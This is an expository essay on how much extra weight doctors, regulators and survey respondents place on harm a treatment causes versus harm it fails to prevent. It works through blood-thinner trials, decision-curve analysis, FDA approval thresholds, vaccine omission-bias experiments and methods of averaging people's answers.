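If a doctor insists on preventing six heart attacks for every stroke the drug causes, the doctor might consider a stroke six times as bad as a heart attack and give no extra weight to causing harm (s = 6, w = 1). Or the doctor might consider a stroke twice as bad and give caused harm three times the weight of prevented harm (s = 2, w = 3). The doctor's prescriptions reveal only the product of s and w. To learn w, we need an independent estimate of s, or a case in which the treatment prevents and causes the same kind of event.

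Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate when a patient should take rivaroxaban, a blood thinner used to stop clots from recurring in the veins or lungs. In a trial, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on rivaroxaban, a relative reduction of 81.2%. The drug also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, a patient should take rivaroxaban when the risk of another clot without it is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. If a bleed is three quarters as bad, as most patients see it, the threshold falls to 4.4%.

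All of this assumes w = 1. Per 100 patients like those in the trial, rivaroxaban prevents about 5.7 clots and causes 4.8 bleeds. If bleeds and clots are equally bad, the drug is worthwhile only if w is below 1.2. If bleeds are three quarters as bad as clots, the limit is 1.6. A doctor with w = 3 would stop prescribing it to the average patient in the trial.

The figure of three quarters may already include some aversion to causing harm. When a patient says how many extra bleeds from a drug would be acceptable to avoid one clot, the answer depends on w × s, the weight on causing harm multiplied by how bad a bleed is relative to a clot. If that product is 0.75, w can be 3 only if the patient thinks a bleed is a quarter as bad as a clot.

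### Decision curves

Many medical choices depend on a prediction, such as the chance that a man has a dangerous form of prostate cancer. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to judge whether a predictive test is worth using. Their method starts from the lowest probability of disease at which a patient or doctor would act, and infers from it how they weigh the harm of acting when the disease is absent against the harm of not acting when it is present.

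Suppose a urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, and so does a biopsy when the risk is above 10%. At that threshold, nine men have an unnecessary biopsy for each cancer found, so the urologist is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A threshold of 20% would imply that it is four times as bad, as *Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains. In general the ratio is (1 − t)/t, where t is the threshold probability. This is a rearrangement of Pauker and Kassirer's formula, which gives the threshold from the ratio.

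The ratio then serves as an exchange rate. The net benefit of a testing strategy is the number of cancers it finds, minus the number of unnecessary biopsies multiplied by t/(1 − t). Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical group of men in which 10% have a dangerous cancer, and a test that detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Out of 1,000 men, the test leads to 40 useful biopsies and 90 unnecessary ones. Doing a biopsy on everyone finds all 100 cancers, at the price of 900 unnecessary biopsies. The net benefits, in cancers found per 1,000 men, are as follows:

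| Threshold | Unnecessary biopsies worth one cancer found | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy only after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 52.6 | 35.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 17.5 |

The best strategy therefore depends on the threshold. Someone with a threshold of 5% should prefer to biopsy everyone, while someone with a threshold of 10% or 20% should use the test. Vickers and colleagues would expect a low threshold from, say, a patient with young children who is anxious to catch a cancer early. They think no patient or doctor could reasonably demand a risk above 20% before agreeing to a prostate biopsy. For skin cancer, where a biopsy is much less invasive, they think a threshold below 3% might be plausible.

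An unnecessary biopsy is a harm that the urologist causes, and at a threshold of 10% it counts for a ninth as much as a cancer that the urologist fails to find. This ratio reflects how much less harmful a biopsy is than a missed cancer, so it can't be read as the urologist's harm weight, w. A urologist who thinks an unnecessary biopsy is a ninth as bad as a missed cancer and has w = 1 will use the same threshold as one who thinks it is a twenty-seventh as bad and has w = 3, so a decision curve does not distinguish between them.

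### Numbers needed to treat and to harm

Doctors often summarise a drug's benefits and harms with two numbers. The number needed to treat is how many patients must take the drug for one to benefit, and the number needed to harm is how many must take it for one to suffer a given side effect. TheNNT's *Oral anticoagulants in non-valvular atrial fibrillation for primary stroke prevention* gives these figures for blood thinners in people with an irregular heartbeat who have never had a stroke. One patient in 25 avoids a stroke, one in 25 has a bleed, and one in 384 has a bleed inside the skull.

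Among 9,600 patients, the drugs would prevent 384 strokes but cause 384 bleeds and 25 bleeds inside the skull. If every bleed were as bad as a stroke, the drugs would at best break even at w = 1. They are worthwhile only because most bleeds do less lasting damage than strokes. The ratio of strokes prevented to bleeds inside the skull is about 15 to 1, so if only those bleeds counted, the drugs could be worthwhile at a much higher w.

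In *When should an effective treatment be used?*, Sinclair, Cook and colleagues calculate a threshold number needed to treat, at which a treatment's risks equal its benefits. A doctor should treat only when the actual number is below this threshold. In the heart-attack example, one patient in 100 has a side effect as bad as a heart attack, so the threshold is 100. If harm counted three times as much as benefit (w = 3), the threshold would be about 33.

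When a drug both causes and prevents the same event, the number needed to treat doesn't show how much harm the drug causes. Treatment 2 raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%, so its number needed to treat is 1/0.3, or 3.3. A drug that saved 30% of patients and killed nobody would have the same number, because the number reflects deaths prevented minus deaths caused, with caused deaths given a weight of 1. TheNNT's figure that one patient in 42 avoids death by taking a blood thinner is also a net figure, because it is based on deaths from any cause. Giving caused deaths a higher weight requires an estimate of how many people the drug killed.

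### Net clinical benefit

Researchers who study blood thinners often do put an explicit weight on harm. Daniel Singer and colleagues did so in 2009, in a study of warfarin that followed 13,559 patients with an irregular heartbeat in California. They defined net clinical benefit as

strokes and other clots prevented per year − 1.5 × bleeds inside the skull caused per year.

According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, the multiplier gave bleeds inside the skull more clinical weight. On this measure, warfarin had a net benefit of 0.68 events per 100 patients per year. IMI PROTECT's *Net Clinical Benefit (NCB)* uses a similar formula with a weight of 1.7 for strokes caused by bleeding. It bases its weights on how many patients die within a year of each event.

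Both numbers are estimates of s. A bleed inside the skull is more likely to kill than a stroke caused by a clot, even in someone who has never taken warfarin. To also penalise doctors for causing the bleed, Singer and colleagues would have needed a second multiplier.

Azoulay, Dell’Aniello and colleagues (2012) tried several weights for bleeds in *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke*, a study of British patients with an irregular heartbeat. Per 100 patients per year, warfarin prevented 0.70 strokes and caused 0.07 bleeds inside the skull. The net benefit was 0.63 at a weight of 1, 0.59 at 1.5 and 0.56 at 2. It would disappear at a total weight of 10. If a bleed is 1.5 times as bad as a stroke, w could be as high as 6.7 before that happened.

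The estimate of 0.07 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.15. At the upper end, the largest acceptable w would be only 3.1. Even then, a doctor with w = 3 should prescribe warfarin, but would refuse rivaroxaban to the average patient in the other trial. Other kinds of bleeding, which this calculation leaves out, would lower the limit further.

### Proposals that do weight causation

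The Hippocratic Oath has inspired several attempts to give causation its own weight. *The Hippocratic Oath, Effect Size, and Utility Theory* (Bordley, 2009) proposes that a physician should choose the treatment most likely to produce an outcome at least as good as an untreated patient's. Bordley shows that this rule determines a utility function for the physician, which may differ from the patient's.

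Suppose we compare a random treated patient with a random untreated one. The utility of an outcome is then the probability that an untreated patient would do no better. When the only outcomes are life and death, survival has a utility of 1, and death has a utility equal to the death rate without treatment. The physician should therefore choose the treatment with the highest survival rate, as a physician with w = 1 would. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same survival rate, so the rule ranks them equally and does not capture the preference for treatment 1 that motivated the harm penalty.

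The rule leads to more cautious choices when there are intermediate outcomes. In the tuberculosis example from *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, untreated patients either die or keep a latent infection. Since none of them does better than a latent infection, a complete cure has the same utility as staying infected. Drug-resistant tuberculosis has the same utility as death, because only the untreated patients who die do no better than it. No treatment scores 31/36, strong antibiotics 7/12, and weak ones 11/36. Bordley's physician would therefore leave the patient untreated, mainly because improving a patient's outcome beyond the best untreated outcome adds no utility under the rule.

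Alternatively, we could compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened to the same patient without treatment. Treatment 1 then has a 100% chance of leaving the patient no worse off, and treatment 2 has a 90% chance. But doing nothing also has a 100% chance, so the rule would never favour treatment over doing nothing. The rule also needs to count benefits.

In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023) let a decision-maker assign one value to saving a patient who would otherwise die and another to killing a patient who would otherwise live. The harm weight w is the second value divided by the first. Since a death is at stake in both cases, the severity is the same, and w measures only the weight given to causing a death.

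Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the method to right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors thread a tube into the artery that leads to the lungs. The data come from a controversial study of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had the procedure. They estimate that the procedure raised the death rate within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points on average. It may still save some patients by showing doctors which treatment to give, so the task is to find those patients.

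The simplest policy in the study depends on a patient's estimated chance of surviving two months and whether the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order. At w = 1, doctors use the catheter only on patients without such an order whose chance of survival is below 50%. As w falls towards 0.5, they extend its use to almost all patients without an order and most of those with one, even though the procedure makes them more likely to die on average. As w rises towards 2, the cutoff falls until nobody gets the catheter.

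A weight of 2 can have such a large effect because nobody knows how many patients the catheter kills, and this version of the policy uses the highest number consistent with the data. If a patient's chances of survival with and without the procedure add up to less than 100%, the procedure must multiply the chance of survival by at least w. If they add up to more than 100%, it must cut the risk of death by a factor of at least w. Few diagnostic procedures are effective enough to satisfy this rule at w = 2. A patient with a 20% chance of survival without the catheter should get it only if it raises that chance to at least 40%, and a patient with a 10% risk of death only if it lowers that risk to 5% or less.

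Ben-Michael and colleagues also try a policy that minimises the largest possible shortfall from the best decision. This policy changes with the weight w in the same direction, but less sharply. Two hospitals using the same weight could therefore treat different patients if they handle uncertainty differently.

A more detailed policy uses ten clinical variables. At w = 1, up to 6% of patients might get the catheter and die because of it, and more than 18% might go without it when it would have saved them. If the weight on harm is high enough that almost nobody gets the catheter, the first figure falls close to zero, but the second rises to as much as 25%, and more patients die on average than at w = 1. Because these percentages are upper limits, the decision-maker accepts extra deaths to prevent harm that may be much rarer than 6%.

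Ben-Michael and colleagues do not recommend any of these weights. They assume the decision-maker already has one, and they vary it from 0.5 to 2 to show how the policy responds. In *Starting Small* (2024), Christy and Kowalski make a related proposal for randomised trials, with a utility function that puts safety before efficacy. According to Strzalecki, their function also penalises a death caused by the new treatment more than it rewards a life saved. They too leave the size of the penalty to be justified on other grounds.

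Fear of lawsuits could provide such a justification, and Strzalecki offers a test to distinguish it from the ethical one. Suppose a doctor withholds a new drug, knowing the patient will probably go home and take an old, over-the-counter one. If the doctor objects to patients dying of drugs, there is little reason to withhold the new drug, since the patient will take a drug either way. But a doctor who fears being sued still has a reason, because the family can't blame the hospital for pills the patient bought elsewhere. If doctors withhold treatment in such cases, their caution reflects the cost of lawsuits rather than the ethics of causing death.

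### What regulators do

Richens and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in support of a relatively large λ, but the guidance on benefit and risk that the agency finalised in October 2023 does not set a ratio by which a drug's benefits must exceed its harms. FDA reviewers write a structured assessment of how serious the disease is, which treatments already exist, the new drug's benefits and risks, and how doctors could manage the risks. They accept greater risks for a serious disease with no good treatment. Companies may also submit quantitative analyses.

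An agency may have an implied weight on harm even if it never states one. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat looked for the FDA's in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). By convention, a trial must be strict enough that a drug with no effect would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter limit keeps more useless drugs and their side effects off the market, but also more drugs that work. Isakov and colleagues estimated the harm from each kind of error using data on how much death and disability different diseases cause, then calculated which limit would minimise the total harm.

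The best limit was around 25% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, and a little over 1% for prostate cancer. The FDA uses 2.5% for both, so it acts as if approving a bad drug were much worse than the estimated harms imply for pancreatic cancer, and less bad for prostate cancer. Those estimates reflect severity alone, so a regulator with an extra aversion to causing harm should be stricter than the calculation recommends for every disease. No single w above 1 can explain why the FDA is stricter for one cancer and more lenient for the other. A simpler explanation is that regulators apply a customary limit without calculating a weight.

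### What "first, do no harm" meant

Supporters of a weight on causation often appeal to medical tradition. Mikhaeil (2026) argues in *The Application Matters* that the tradition doesn't support them, drawing on a history by Cedric Smith. The words "first, do no harm" don't appear in the Hippocratic Oath or in the other writings attributed to Hippocrates. Smith traces them to Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century English physician. The phrase comes with no wider theory of how to apply it.

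Taken literally, the maxim would rule out nearly all of medicine. The American physician Louis Lasagna pointed out that only inert remedies are guaranteed to do no harm, and wanted doctors to weigh possible gains against possible harms. Everyone who puts a finite weight on harm agrees with him. But Mikhaeil argues that once we stop taking the maxim literally, its obscure origin leaves us with no guide to what it means.

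A similar line in the Hippocratic *Epidemics* advises physicians to make a habit of two things, "to help, or at least to do no harm", and calls the physician a servant of the art. Mikhaeil takes this as advice about a physician's character and duties towards the patient being treated. Following the ethicist Lynn Jansen, Mikhaeil suggests that the duty to do no harm limits the duty to help. Physicians want their patients' lives to go well in general, but as professionals they may not pursue this by damaging a patient's health. For example, a surgeon should not remove a healthy finger so that the patient can collect insurance money, however useful the money would be.

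On this interpretation, the rule restricts which goods a physician may pursue at the expense of health. It gives no guidance about treatment 2, which risks health for the sake of health. So even someone who fully accepts the rule would need another source for a ratio of benefit to harm.

Mikhaeil also thinks that weighting outcomes means taking the wrong point of view. In 1835, four mathematicians, including Siméon Denis Poisson, reported to the French Academy of Sciences on operations for stones, and wrote that statistics must first "lose sight of the man taken in isolation". Medical ethics starts from that individual, and the balance between benefits and risks should depend on the individual's own values. Mikhaeil wants statisticians to estimate those benefits and risks more accurately and leave the choice to the patient and the physician. Mikhaeil thinks statisticians could do more good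 by helping to reduce unequal access to care, a concern that several recent medical school oaths emphasise.

Koch and colleagues had already defended the weight in their response to the roulette example. They hold that a physician may reasonably prefer standard care to a treatment with better average results, to avoid making a patient worse off, and that this preference expresses the principle of "do no harm". A physician can have this preference without support from Hippocrates, so the history of the maxim doesn't refute them, but it does remove a reason for other people to share the preference. A patient who wants the best chance of survival has no obvious reason to accept a lower one because of how the physician feels about causing death.

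Leaving the choice to the patient works well for a drug like rivaroxaban, where there is time to discuss how bad a bleed would be. It works less well for the catheter, because many patients in intensive care are too ill to discuss it, and someone else has to decide how much risk of killing them is acceptable. If a hospital has no policy, each doctor will apply a different implied weight to harm, and a patient's treatment will depend on who is on duty.

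## Trade-offs elicited from people

A hospital that wants a single policy could ask the people it treats how heavily to weigh the harm it causes. If that weight expresses what people value, we can't derive it from a formula or a maxim, so it makes sense to measure it. Asking also gives a say to those who will bear the risk. Cook wanted to find the deontologist's limit this way but had no data. Health economists and psychologists have collected a good deal of data, though mostly to answer other questions.

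### How much risk patients accept

Health economists often report a patient's maximum acceptable risk, the highest risk of a side effect that the patient would tolerate in return for a given benefit. One way to find it is to vary the risk until the patient's choice changes, as in *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*. Participants imagined that they had joint pain and a 60% chance of developing rheumatoid arthritis within two years, and that a treatment would lower this to 20%. The researchers then raised or lowered one side-effect risk at a time.

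Choice experiments measure the maximum acceptable risk less directly. Participants choose repeatedly between two hypothetical treatments, and a statistical model estimates how much weight each benefit and risk has in their choices. The maximum acceptable risk, in percentage points, is the weight of the benefit divided by the weight of one percentage point of risk.

In *Multiple sclerosis patients' benefit-risk preferences* (2009), 651 patients made choices of this kind and cared most about delaying disability. They would accept a 0.38% annual risk (about one in 263) of death or disability from PML if a treatment cut relapses from four to one and delayed progression by five years instead of three. PML is a brain infection that can follow treatment with the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab.

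The ratio of 263 mostly reflects how much worse death is than multiple sclerosis, because the treatment's benefit is fewer relapses and a later decline, not fewer deaths. It is therefore not a harm weight. As with the bleeds that rivaroxaban causes, the answers give only the product of severity, s, and the weight on causing harm, w. The same patients would accept a 0.39% annual risk of death from liver failure and a 0.48% risk of death from leukaemia. The treatment causes both deaths, so the difference must come from how patients see the two illnesses.

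The FDA has used a survey like this, which asked 540 people with obesity to choose between weight-loss devices. According to *Incorporating patient preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death (one in 10,000) in return for losing about 10% of their body weight for five years. Citeline's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reports that the agency relied partly on the survey when it approved Maestro, a pacemaker-like implant that controls hunger, even though the device had missed its targets in the main trial.

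A choice experiment with a risk of death on both sides would isolate w. But patients who accept a risk for themselves have agreed to it, so their answers can't show how wrong it would be to impose that risk on someone else.

Patients may also choose differently in practice than they say they would. *Is the risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy the real reason* follows people who continued or stopped natalizumab, and concludes that their decisions depended less than expected on their objective risk of PML and more on their own and their neurologists' subjective views.

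### Vaccines that kill some children

The best-known studies of how people weigh causing death concern vaccines. In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) told 53 undergraduates about a disease that kills 10 of every 10,000 children and a vaccine that always prevents it but kills some children through side effects. The students gave the highest death rate from side effects at which they thought the government should make the vaccine compulsory.

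If the vaccine kills d children in 10,000 who would otherwise have lived, it prevents 10 deaths and causes d. Someone who accepts a rate of at most d therefore gives a caused death about 10/d times the weight of a prevented one. Severity cancels out because the harm and the benefit are both measured in deaths.

Only 9% of students would tolerate 9 or 10 deaths from the vaccine, as we would expect from someone with w = 1. Another 57% would tolerate between 1 and 8, which implies weights from about 1.1 to 10. And 23% would tolerate none, so their weight was above 10 and may have been infinite. The rest gave no usable answer.

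The students then considered a version in which the vaccine kills only children who would have died of the disease anyway. Caused harm is now zero by the counterfactual formula, so the programme is worthwhile at any weight on harm. The share who accepted the maximum rate of 9 deaths rose from 9% to 47%, and 68% of students accepted a higher rate than before. This is good evidence that people care about the quantity the formula measures. But about half still didn't accept a programme that would save one child in 10,000 and make none worse off. They must have objected to something else, such as compulsion.

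A second experiment helps to estimate how much this matters. Twenty-four students gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would vaccinate their own child, and at which they would support a law. The averages were 5.5 and 5.8 per 10,000, for implied weights of about 1.8 and 1.7. In another version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so that the only deaths were from flu. The students should then have accepted any rate below 10, but for their own child the average limit was only 7.1. They seem to have wanted a net gain of about 2.9 lives per 10,000 before bothering with a vaccine at all. If they wanted the same gain from the vaccine with side effects, then

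10 − w × 5.46 = 2.88, so w = 1.3.

On this reading, more than half of the apparent extra weight had nothing to do with causing death.

Ritov and Baron also told the students that a chemical in the body of 1 child in 100 made the vaccine dangerous, that nobody could test for it, and that the overall risks were the same as before. The average limit for one's own child fell from 5.5 to 3.2 deaths, which raises the implied weight from 1.8 to 3.1. Gelman and Mikhaeil might approve of this change, because the chemical makes the harm depend on who the child is, as in their snakebite example. Ritov and Baron's own explanation is that people hesitate to act when they notice that information is missing, even if they can't obtain it. A similar remark about who was vulnerable to the flu had no clear effect.

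In the final experiment, 40 students knew how many children the vaccine would kill and wrote down how many the flu would have to kill before they would vaccinate. They could write any number.

| Vaccine deaths per 100,000 | Average flu deaths required per 100,000 | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,584 | 258 |
| 100 | 4,316 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 10,693 | 11 |

When the vaccine was a hundred times as deadly, the students required only about four times as many flu deaths. No constant weight fits these averages, and even the lowest weight they imply is six times the 1.8 from the second experiment.

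### The dispute over omission bias

Ritov and Baron call this reluctance omission bias, a tendency to prefer harmful omissions to acts that do equal or less harm. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, doubt that either "omission" or "bias" is the right word for it. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults about a vaccine whose risks balanced those of the disease. Anyone who puts a weight above 1 on caused harm should refuse it, yet a clear majority of each group chose it. Taken literally, this implies that most people's weight is 1 or less, unless they saw some other advantage in vaccination. Connolly and Reb also argue that the measures in earlier studies could make it look as if most people opposed vaccination when they didn't.

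In their data, people chose whichever option they expected to regret less if it turned out badly, which meant vaccinating for some and not vaccinating for others. Few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices. If they are right, the weight implied by a parent's choice partly measures how bad the parent expects to feel, which is different from how much a child's death matters.

Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, replied with new data in which the bias still appeared. They now think it depends mainly on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and less on whether they act. They also found people with the opposite bias, who prefer to act, but argue that omission bias is a concern even if only a substantial minority have it. An earlier study that Ritov and Baron describe found roughly such a minority. The disease in that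 study would kill 20% of patients and the treatment 15%, and in 13% of cases people refused the treatment because they didn't want to be responsible for deaths. If the outcomes are independent, the ratio of benefit to harm is 1.4, so these people gave caused harm a weight above 1.4.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2021) pooled 21 samples from 13 articles. On average, people judged harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions by 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, and there was some sign of publication bias. The asymmetry is probably real, but an average in standard deviations can't be converted into a harm weight. People who require 1.1 lives saved for each life taken could show the same gap in blame as people who require 50. A harm weight also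 applies to decisions, where the evidence for the asymmetry is weaker.

### Shocks for money

The vaccine questions were hypothetical. In an experiment that Molly Crockett led, volunteers made decisions with real consequences. The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes 80 pairs of strangers, each with a decider and a receiver who never learned who the other was. Deciders chose in private between amounts of money for themselves and numbers of mildly painful electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for the receiver. One of their 150 to 160 choices then took effect. The average prices per shock were:

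| Who receives the shock | Money given up to prevent one | Money required to add one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| the decider | 20p | 30p | 1.5 |
| the receiver | 40p | 50p | 1.25 |

The study attracted attention for finding that people paid twice as much to spare a stranger pain as to spare themselves. This factor of 2 compares another person's pain with one's own, so it isn't a harm weight. The comparison between adding a shock and failing to prevent one is closer to a harm weight, and it gives 1.25 when the receiver gets the shock. But deciders also wanted an extra 10p to add a shock to themselves, which wrongs nobody. People generally demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it, which could explain the whole difference.

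Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, give the model behind these experiments. If the more painful option brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, its value to the decider is

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where κ, between 0 and 1, measures aversion to harm. The option is worth taking when the money per extra shock exceeds κ/(1 − κ), so raising κ from 1/2 to 2/3 doubles the price of a shock. The best-fitting model has one κ for the decider's own pain and a higher one for the receiver's.

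People can demand a high price to hurt a stranger because they give the stranger's pain more weight, or because they value money less when they earn it by hurting someone. κ can be high in either case. Yu and colleagues report brain scans that favour the second explanation. In people who were especially reluctant to shock others, a region that responds to rewards reacted less to money gained from shocking the receiver, while no region's response to pain followed the same pattern. If the second explanation is right, the experiment measures a distaste for profiting from harm. A doctor who gives a risky drug to save the patient isn't profiting from the harm, so that distaste shouldn't affect how heavily the doctor weighs it.

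Volz, Welborn and Gobel (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, replicated the finding that people are more reluctant to shock others than themselves for money. This difference depends on how the experimenter presents the money. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, Zhang, Ni and Li (2025) let 80 volunteers trade shocks either for gains or for smaller losses. The volunteers were more averse to shocking others than themselves when the money was a gain, but the difference disappeared when it was a loss avoided. In a second study with 46 volunteers, a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin restored the difference, and volunteers became more likely to describe the task as harming someone.

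### Trolleys and self-driving cars

Trolley dilemmas, like the vaccine questions, involve lives on both sides. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues found that about four in five people approved of diverting a trolley from five workers towards one, but only about half approved of pushing a man in front of it to save five. Each act kills one person and saves five, so most people put a weight below 5 on the harm of diverting the trolley, while the typical weight for pushing is close to 5. People seem to distinguish between these killings much as deontologists do, and a single w can't represent that distinction.

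*Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* (Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon, 2014) found that people were more willing to kill one person to save, for example, 500 people than to save five. So some people who refuse to kill one to save five have a finite threshold above which they would do it, but comparing two numbers so far apart doesn't show where that threshold is.

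The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions. Visitors slightly preferred that the car stay on course, but this was one of the weakest of the nine preferences studied, while the preference for saving more lives was one of the strongest. No group had more than five members, so a visitor who gave caused harm a weight above 5 and otherwise cared only about numbers would never have made the car swerve. Such visitors must have been rare. However, all the visitors were volunteers judging a machine's choice between two groups already in danger, perhaps the situation where causing a death seems least objectionable.

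### People who refuse to trade

Some people reject every trade, so researchers who average people's trade-offs have to include them or leave them out. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* leaves them out. Patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, chose between treatments, and the researchers grouped them by how they chose. One group weighed benefits against risks. Its members would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from the treatment in return for two more years without a relapse, if there was no risk of a severe reaction and daily life was only slightly limited. Another group chose whichever treatment had the lower risk of death. The 8% figure describes only the first group, because a maximum acceptable risk can't be calculated for people who don't trade. The non-traders were more likely to be older and to have no college degree, so leaving them out also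 changes whose values the figure represents.

Psychologists call a value protected if someone refuses to trade it for any benefit. Baron and Leshner tested whether people mean such refusals in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000). In one experiment, 63 people considered eight actions that would each do some harm but prevent more of the same kind, such as a vaccination programme that would kill 100 children and save 1,000. They said whether causing such harm could ever be acceptable and how much of it they would allow. Some then tried to think of a benefit large enough to justify the harm.

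In the group that did this for half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed the same on the others. In the group that did it for all eight, the average limit rose from 46% to 51% of the harm prevented, so the implied weight on caused harm fell from about 2.2 to 2.0. Absolute refusals declined much more than the weights did. Some people thought of a sufficient benefit but still said that no benefit could be enough.

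In another experiment, 49 people played a regulator who could approve genetically engineered wheat. Some said they would accept no risk of a particular harm, such as fatal allergies or the extinction of a wild plant. When the wheat's benefit was certain, they still approved it in 43% of these cases if the probability of harm was 1 in 10 million, and in 8% if it was 1 in 10. Anyone who gave the harm infinite weight would have rejected the wheat at both probabilities. Baron and Leshner admit that these people may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero, as some absolutists recommend.

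Baron and Leshner suggest measuring trade-offs at small risks, where even people with protected values will make them, and extrapolating to larger ones. In the vaccine answers, however, the average weight was 258 when the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000 and 11 when it killed 1,000, so extrapolating from the smallest risk would have overstated the weight for the largest by a factor of more than 20.

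### Quantity and framing

The fall from 258 to 11 illustrates a wider problem. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, argues that when people put a number on a good, they often report how important that kind of good is and ignore how much of it is at stake. Someone who thinks "a vaccine shouldn't kill children" may write down a large number of flu deaths with little regard for how many children the vaccine kills. Dividing the flu deaths by the vaccine deaths then produces a precise weight that the person never had in mind.

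Good survey design can help people take the size of a risk into account. According to *Patients at the center of regulatory decisions*, respondents in the weight-loss survey passed a test of whether their choices responded to it. People probably find the amounts harder to ignore when they choose between complete options than when they fill in a blank.

The wording of a question also affects people's moral judgements. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combines 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described the same outcome positively or negatively, for instance as lives saved or lives lost. Judgements differed by 0.50 standard deviations in the published studies and by 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. The corrected effect is small, but it is about half the size of the average difference between acts and omissions in the meta-analysis by Yeung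 and colleagues. A survey that described only the vaccine's deaths as "children killed" could therefore produce a good part of the asymmetry it was meant to measure.

### Which average?

Even if we solve these problems and everyone gives a considered answer, people will still disagree, as the range of answers about vaccines shows, and a policy needs one number. For example, seven people might answer Ritov and Baron's question about a disease that kills 10 children in 10,000.

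| Person | Most vaccine deaths accepted per 10,000 | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 1.25 |
| D | 5 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 10 |
| G | 0 | infinite |

The group's weight depends on how we combine the answers and what we do about G. The last column below assumes that, after some questioning, G accepts one vaccine death in 100,000, which implies w = 100.

| Method | G refuses every trade | Leave G out | G settles at w = 100 |
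|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the weights | infinite | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| Median weight | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Mean of the accepted deaths, converted to a weight | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

As with Cook's proposed survey, one absolutist makes the mean of the weights infinite. Even after G agrees to a trade, G's answer alone raises the mean from 3.4 to 17.2. The method in the last row gives G little influence because the number of accepted deaths can't fall below zero, however strongly someone objects.

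This arithmetic probably explains part of the gap between Ritov and Baron's results. The 1.8 comes from averaging accepted vaccine deaths, as in the last row. The 258, 43 and 11 come from averaging required flu deaths, which is the same as averaging the weights, so a few very large answers can dominate them. The mean of the weights is never lower than the result of the other method, and it is far higher when people disagree a lot. The same opinions can therefore produce a low or a high weight, depending on which side of the trade people are asked to fill in.

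The median is easier to defend than either, because it matches what a majority would vote for. Four of the seven would accept a vaccine that kills 5 children in 10,000, but only three would accept one that kills 6. However, a vote doesn't measure how much people have at stake, and it gives F and G a policy they find abhorrent. No average is needed for a drug that each patient can take or refuse. Cleveland Clinic researchers found wide disagreement when they surveyed people with multiple sclerosis, so in *A window into patients' perceptions of the risks of multiple sclerosis therapies* they stress the importance of starting conversations with patients about which risks are acceptable.

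### A value or a bias?

Ritov and Baron think people should correct the extra weight they give to caused harm, rather than governments adopting it. Like Kowalczyk in the suitcase case, they argue that if chance decides who dies, everyone would want you to kill five people rather than let ten die. They grant that the distinction between acts and omissions is usually a useful guide, because people who do harm tend to have worse intentions than people who allow it and often know more about the consequences. But neither difference exists for a parent who knows both death rates and wants the child to live, so on their view the reluctant parent is applying a good rule where the reasons for it are absent.

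Some of Ritov and Baron's students defended the rule by saying that they would feel more responsible for a death from the vaccine. Ritov and Baron reply that it is selfish to base the decision on regret, because the decision-maker feels the regret but somebody else dies. This is persuasive about regret but less persuasive about responsibility, since someone can believe that they would be more responsible, not merely that they would feel so.

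Baron and Leshner quote the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who criticises cost-benefit analysis for ignoring norms that prohibit trading higher goods for lower ones. On her view, a refusal to trade can be a correct answer, and a researcher who keeps probing until the person names a price has replaced the value with something else. Baron's list of irrelevant factors that distort valuations raises a similar difficulty, because it includes whether human action or nature reduced the good. A person who thinks that killing is worse than letting die considers that factor relevant. We need an argument that w should be 1 before we can call this person's response a bias. Ritov and Baron reply that defenders of the distinction also assume what is in dispute, because they rely on intuitions about cases without showing that those intuitions are reliable.

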